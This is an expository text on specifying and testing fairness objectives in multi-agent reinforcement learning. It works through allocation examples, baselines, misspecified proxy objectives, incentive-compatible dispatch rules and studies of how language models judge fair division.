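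Another of their examples shows that measuring fairness on the average outcome can miss which objective is already behind. Suppose the two objectives have received 0 and 5 so far. A safe action brings them to (5, 5), while a risky one leads to (0, 10) or (10, 1) with equal probability. The risky action scores 27.5 on the average outcome, against 25 for the safe one. If each run is scored first and the scores are then averaged, the risky action gets only 5, while the safe one still gets 25.

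In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (2026), Chouaki and colleagues train for fairness within each run. They make each agent's policy depend on the returns so far and update it with the score of the complete episode. They test this on three agents that can make nine deliveries to three types of household. Three deliveries to each type score 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and no other division scores more than 24. Their method averaged about 25, and they conclude that the learned policies must be fair. However, that average shows only that at least a third of the runs divided the deliveries equally.

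Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite position. They say a learner should maximise the welfare of expected returns, because welfare functions are non-linear and maximising expected welfare therefore can't guarantee fairness. Non-linearity explains why the two criteria disagree, but it doesn't show which one is right. A better argument for their position is that scoring each run separately doesn't show whether the same recipient always loses. Always giving one recipient 45 of 100 units and the other 55 gets the same score as choosing at random in each run who gets the 55, although the random choice is clearly fairer over many runs.

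In BiasedDM, the expected variance within a run can be split into these two kinds of unfairness:

expected variance = (1/5) Σ (E[zᵢ] − 0.2)² + (1/5) Σ Var(zᵢ)

The first sum measures lasting differences between recipients, and the second measures luck.

| Policy | Lasting differences | Luck | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rotation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random recipient at every step | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
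| About 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26 units every time | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| One random recipient gets the whole run | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always recipient 5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Fairness on average measures only lasting differences. Fairness in each run measures both kinds, but it can't distinguish the second row from the third, or the fourth from the fifth.

Economists call the two ideas ex-ante and ex-post fairness. As *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) explains, choosing each recipient uniformly at random is exactly fair ex ante, but ex-post fairness must hold in every possible outcome. Random choice doesn't guarantee that, since it could give all 100 units to one recipient. The two standards can conflict. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) includes one allocation that is envy-free ex ante but has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free ex post, and another that is not envy-free ex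 ante but has a 99% chance of being envy-free ex post.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) suggests scoring individual runs when a single run is what matters, and using average outcomes when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. The taxi firm's drivers return every day, so a good day can offset a bad one, and the designer could score shares over a week or a month. A household that applies for housing once has no later run to offset a bad outcome.

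## Writing the objective and testing the trained policy

Choosing between single runs and averages is one of seven decisions that a designer should write down before training. If the designer leaves one out, whoever writes the code has to make it, often without noticing.

1. Who are the recipients, and can anyone count as two?
2. Which quantity should be equal across them: units received, benefit, or units divided by a need weight?
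3. Whose payoff counts as system utility, and who supplies the numbers?
4. Which fairness function turns the equalised quantity into a score?
5. What period does the score cover, and does it apply to each run or to the average of many?
6. What is the trade-off weight, and in what units are utility and fairness?
7. May the allocator withhold the resource?

Designers can easily confuse fairness with utility if they use the word "value" for both. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) points out that a recipient's valuation often means the value that others get from giving resources to that recipient. In its example of a grant budget, equal treatment gives each of five proposals $40,000, regardless of how productive each one is.

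"Equal units" also contains an assumption about needs. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal template for stating fairness measures, defines strict equity as giving all recipients exactly what they need. Under this definition, equality is a case of strict equity if we stipulate that equal amounts meet everyone's needs. If the designer writes that stipulation down, people who know the recipients can dispute it.

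### The BiasedDM objective, written badly and well

"Maximise half the total reward minus half the variance of reward across recipients" is a poor specification for BiasedDM because it doesn't define "reward". Three programmers could follow it faithfully and get three different policies.

| Total computed on | Variance computed on | Best units for recipients 1 to 5 | System utility |
|---|---|---|---|
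| Payoffs | Payoffs | 34, 24, 17, 14, 11 | 48.8 |
| Payoffs | Shares | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100 |
| Units | Units | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 60 |

When both terms use payoffs, the decision maker earns between 6.8 and 11.2 from each recipient, and less overall than under equal shares. When the variance is computed from shares, the fairness term is too small to matter at this weight. When both terms use units, the total is always 100, so only the variance affects training.

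A better specification answers all seven questions. The recipients are the five in BiasedDM, and none can register twice. The quantity to equalise is zᵢ, recipient i's share of the 100 units in an episode. Utility is the decision maker's average payoff per step, Σ vᵢzᵢ. The fairness function is minus the variance of the shares, divided by its maximum of 0.16, and it applies to each complete episode without past discounting. The allocator must assign every unit. Suppose the designer also wants the worst-off recipient to get 16 units. That leads to a weight of β = 0.8:

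maximise 0.2 · Σ vᵢzᵢ − 0.8 · Var(z)/0.16

In these units, the gap between neighbouring shares at the best allocation is 0.08(1 − β)/β, which is 0.02 at β = 0.8. The recipients then get 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 units, which gives a system utility of 64 and a variance of 0.0008. One more point of system utility justifies at most 0.0004 more variance.

The minimum of 16 units isn't a full specification by itself. An allocator that maximised utility subject to that minimum would give recipients 1 to 4 exactly 16 units each and recipient 5 the other 36, for a utility of 68.

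### Comparing the policy with simple rules

Random choice and strict rotation are the first baselines to try. On the objective above, random choice scores 0.112, rotation 0.120 and the best policy 0.124. A trained policy that scores below 0.120 isn't worth using.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) show in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* how informative such baselines can be. They had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 other models of varying ability, treating each task as a job opportunity for the model that received it. The score was efficiency, measured as correct answers relative to computing cost, multiplied by fairness, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts. The best of the 20 models scored 30.1. Choosing at random scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20, and always choosing the recipient with the fewest tasks scored 36.5, higher than all of them.

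All of these 2025 models were more efficient than random choice, so they did use the information they had about ability, but they did worse on fairness. Shi and colleagues kept only the last three turns in the models' prompts, which may have made it harder to keep the counts even.

### Changing the payoffs and the weight

The next test is to reverse the payoffs, so that recipient 1 yields 1.0 and recipient 5 yields 0.2, and train again. A resource-only learner gives recipient 1 about 20 units both before and after the reversal. A value-equalising learner cuts recipient 1's allocation from 44 units to 9, while the intended policy raises it from 16 units to 24.

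Most methods require retraining when the payoffs change, because the trained network learned from the old payoffs and would keep acting on them. With fair-only optimisation or GIFF, the designer can instead replace the utility estimates directly. Under random choice, a recipient's count varies by about 4 units from episode to episode, so the designer should average over about 50 episodes to reduce the error to about 0.6.

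Comparing shares with 1/payoff requires no retraining. If vᵢzᵢ is about the same for every recipient, the policy is equalising the decision maker's totals. The slope of a line fitted to log zᵢ against log vᵢ measures this, with −1 meaning equal totals and 0 meaning equal shares. The slope is about 0.25 for the intended policy and about −0.7 for the poor specification with payoffs in both terms. Because the slope describes the policy's behaviour, it doesn't always show what is in the reward vector. For example, alpha-fairness at α = 1 produces a slope of 0 whether the vector contains units or payoffs.

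The gap to the frontier is the best utility possible at the policy's variance minus the utility the policy achieved. It is 0 for the intended policy, 5.7 for random choice and 34 for equal totals. Real problems rarely have a formula for the frontier, but a designer who knows the utility of every possible assignment in a recorded episode can compute the best allocation in hindsight. A policy that has to decide as requests arrive usually can't match that allocation, so measuring the gap this way overstates the policy's faults.

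The last test is to train at a range of weights β. With the scaled objective, utility should fall from 100 to 60 as β rises from 0 to 1, with most of the change between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Utility stays near 60 at every β, and shares don't respond to reversed payoffs | The reward vector contains only resource counts | Add a separate utility reward |
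| Low-payoff recipients get the most units, and utility drops below 60 as β rises | The fairness term uses the decision maker's payoffs | Compute fairness on shares |
| Recipient 5 gets everything until β is almost 1 | The variance is tiny compared with utility | Divide each by its maximum |
| Variance is near zero because the allocator withholds most units | The fairness function rates "nothing for anyone" as perfect | Require every unit to go to someone, or use a social welfare function |
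| Recipient 5's share keeps growing in a long run | Late units barely change the shares | Discount past allocations |
| Shares are equal on average but not within runs | The policy is close to random, or its objective uses average outcomes | Score each run |
| Shares respond correctly, but utility is far below the frontier | Estimation errors, or a utility model trained on different allocations | Train longer, or retrain the utility model |

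### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an objective omits something people care about. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and human utility is continuous and rises with each of them. A robot optimises a proxy objective that rises with only some of the attributes. Limited resources force trade-offs: a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

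Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the state wouldn't be final.

That might be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad. The second theorem gives the conditions under which human utility is certain to end up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy omits. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Also, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Here that means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some proxies.

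One of their examples is a content platform that cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the proxy contains only two of the four, total utility rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two the designers choose.

In BiasedDM, the first theorem's conclusion describes an allocator that maximises utility and ignores fairness. This allocator always serves recipient 5, which reduces fairness to its minimum of −0.16. The harm is limited, though, because no policy can produce a variance above 0.16 or a utility below 20.

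The resource-only learner also omits an attribute, utility, from its objective, but its utility doesn't fall to the minimum. The proof requires that reducing the omitted attribute can always increase the others. Once the shares are equal, reducing utility can't make them more equal, so the learner has no incentive to reduce it, and utility depends on chance. In the earlier two-round example with payoffs of 10 and 1, the learner is as likely to earn 20 as 2.

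The value-equalising learner also falls outside the theorem, but because it optimises for the wrong quantity rather than too few quantities. Equal totals are worse than equal shares in both utility and resource fairness, so no objective that increases with both could prefer them.

A badly chosen β is a different problem, because the objective then includes both quantities. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They were responding to Neth's criticism that omitting attributes is only one way of simplifying human values. They prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, there is an objective of this kind that brings true value down to η or lower when optimised without limit if and only if some outcome on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or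 less.

Under the better specification above, the worst policy on BiasedDM's frontier always serves recipient 5 and scores −0.6. An unscaled weight of 0.5 produces exactly this policy. The theorem establishes only that a bad objective exists, and Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely a designer is to choose one. A policy trained with the wrong weight can still be on the frontier, so measuring its gap to the frontier won't reveal the mistake. Somebody has to look at the shares and decide whether they are acceptable.

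Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, which are to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes and to let people revise the objective regularly. The taxi firm could use the first by fixing how many trips each driver gets and optimising only who gets which trip. In the two-round example, this would raise utility from 2 to 20 without changing any driver's number of trips.

### When recipients report their own valuations

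DECAF relies on truthful reports, which becomes a problem when people supply the numbers. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that sharing in BiasedDM could involve recipient 5 learning to report a smaller difference between getting the unit and going without it. A trained estimator may well do this because its reward includes fairness, but a driver who supplied the number would not have that reason.

How people can gain by lying about their benefit depends on the allocation rule. Suppose Ann and Ben share 30 trips, each worth 1 to either of them. If the dispatcher maximises total reported value, Ann can get all 30 trips by reporting 2 per trip. If the dispatcher equalises reported benefit, she gains by understating the value of a trip. When she reports 0.5, she gets 20 trips and Ben gets 10, so each appears to gain 10, but her real gain is 20. If the dispatcher equalises the number of trips, it doesn't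 need their reports, so neither can gain by lying. This is another argument for equalising resources by default.

A rule is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is each recipient's best strategy. The classic example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Say a trip is worth £5 to Ann and £2 to Ben. If both bid truthfully, Ann wins, pays £2 and gains £3. Ben could win by bidding £10, but he would pay £5 for a trip worth £2.

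Such a rule can include fairness if the dispatcher computes fairness from trip counts. Suppose Ben has had fewer trips, so the dispatcher adds £4 to his £2 bid. His total of £6 beats Ann's £5, and he pays £1, the lowest bid that would still have won. His bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays, so he can't gain by lying about this trip. If the £4 depended on his own reports of past benefit, he could increase it by understating that benefit, and the guarantee would fail.

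The guarantee also covers only one trip at a time. Over a whole day, Ben might bid low for a poor trip to stay behind and save his bonus for a better one. Payments are often unacceptable, too. A housing programme can't reasonably charge homeless applicants, and bids in money favour richer people.

Without payments, the dispatcher could let recipients choose one item each in a random order. Each does best by choosing their favourite remaining item, but the rule doesn't account for how strongly they prefer it. In the earlier example of the airport run and the short hop, the total would fall from 17 to 13 whenever Ann chose first.

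### Fair-PPO and a three-part objective

Other recent work also keeps fairness separate from the learners' own rewards. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, present Fair-PPO, which subtracts a penalty from the objective of PPO, the algorithm that FEN and SOTO also use. The basic penalty compares two groups, such as people with and without a mobility impairment:

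penalty = a · |gap in average past rewards| + b · |gap in average predicted rewards|

One of their tests simulates a hospital where three learners choose wards for patients, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. The penalty uses the patients' rewards, although the patients aren't learners. As in DECAF, the designer can therefore base fairness on one quantity and performance on another.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between groups |
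|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO (a = 0.5, b = 0.25) | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO (a = 0.25, b = 0.5) | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| PPO without a penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

The fairest setting reduced the gap by 22% compared with plain PPO but treated 35% fewer patients. The penalty's share of that loss is unclear because La Malfa and colleagues report 105.9 patients a day for plain PPO in one comparison and 63.9 in another. The gap is also an absolute difference, so it can shrink simply because both groups get less.

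Comparing groups can miss inequality within them. Suppose a designer put recipients 1 and 5 of BiasedDM in one group and recipients 2, 3 and 4 in the other. Giving 40 units to recipient 5 and 60 to recipient 4 would produce an average of 20 in both groups, so the gap would be zero. Utility would be 88, but three recipients would get nothing.

*The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) uses an objective with three terms instead of two. In one application, 5,600 households each choose among 10 schedules for using electricity. The objective is a weighted sum of the whole grid's inefficiency, the households' average discomfort and the standard deviation of that discomfort, with weights that sum to 1. Fairness thus depends on the households' discomfort and not on the grid operator's gains. The objective needs a separate term for average discomfort because the standard deviation,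 like the variance, measures only spread.

The households pass along two running totals, the sum of their discomforts and the sum of the squares. Anyone who has these totals and the number of households can compute the standard deviation, so no central party has to collect each household's discomfort. For three households with discomforts of 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 6 and 14, and the standard deviation is √(14/3 − (6/3)²) ≈ 0.82.

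Nikolíc and colleagues tried 5,151 combinations of weights on each dataset. Fairness improved sharply for the electricity data, where discomfort was initially very unequal, but hardly at all for the bike-sharing data, where it was already even. Only 17 of the bike-sharing solutions were on the Pareto frontier. An exact solver would reach the frontier whenever all three weights are positive, so the other solutions, apart from any duplicates, show how far the solver fell short. A sweep over weights can therefore test the solver as well as the objective.

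### Equal amounts and equal benefit in language models

A designer might also ask a language model to make the allocation. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, divide goods as people do. One of their examples shows that people who receive the same number of goods may not benefit equally. The first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the second, their benefits are 45 and 40. If the first person gets the third good and the second person gets the first, both benefits are 35.

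When the models had to produce a fair division, they rarely equalised benefit unless the same division also left nobody envious, whereas people equalised it much more often. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal benefit when picking from a list of divisions. A designer who relied on such a model could get a different fairness standard by changing the format of the question. Failing to equalise benefit isn't always a fault, since both people in the example are better off with 45 and 40 than with 35 each.

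These models are now old, but newer ones also differ from people when they judge their own share. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten items among four pirates. The models' answers matched the people's 55% to 67% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the main comparison, reached only 61%. The models generally applied stricter standards of fairness and almost never accepted a swap that left them worse off but helped someone else. Their reasoning also depended on whether the question was about accepting a share or swapping it. Fine-tuning two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to imitate the most common response. A taxi firm therefore still has to ask its drivers to find out whether they consider their shares fair.
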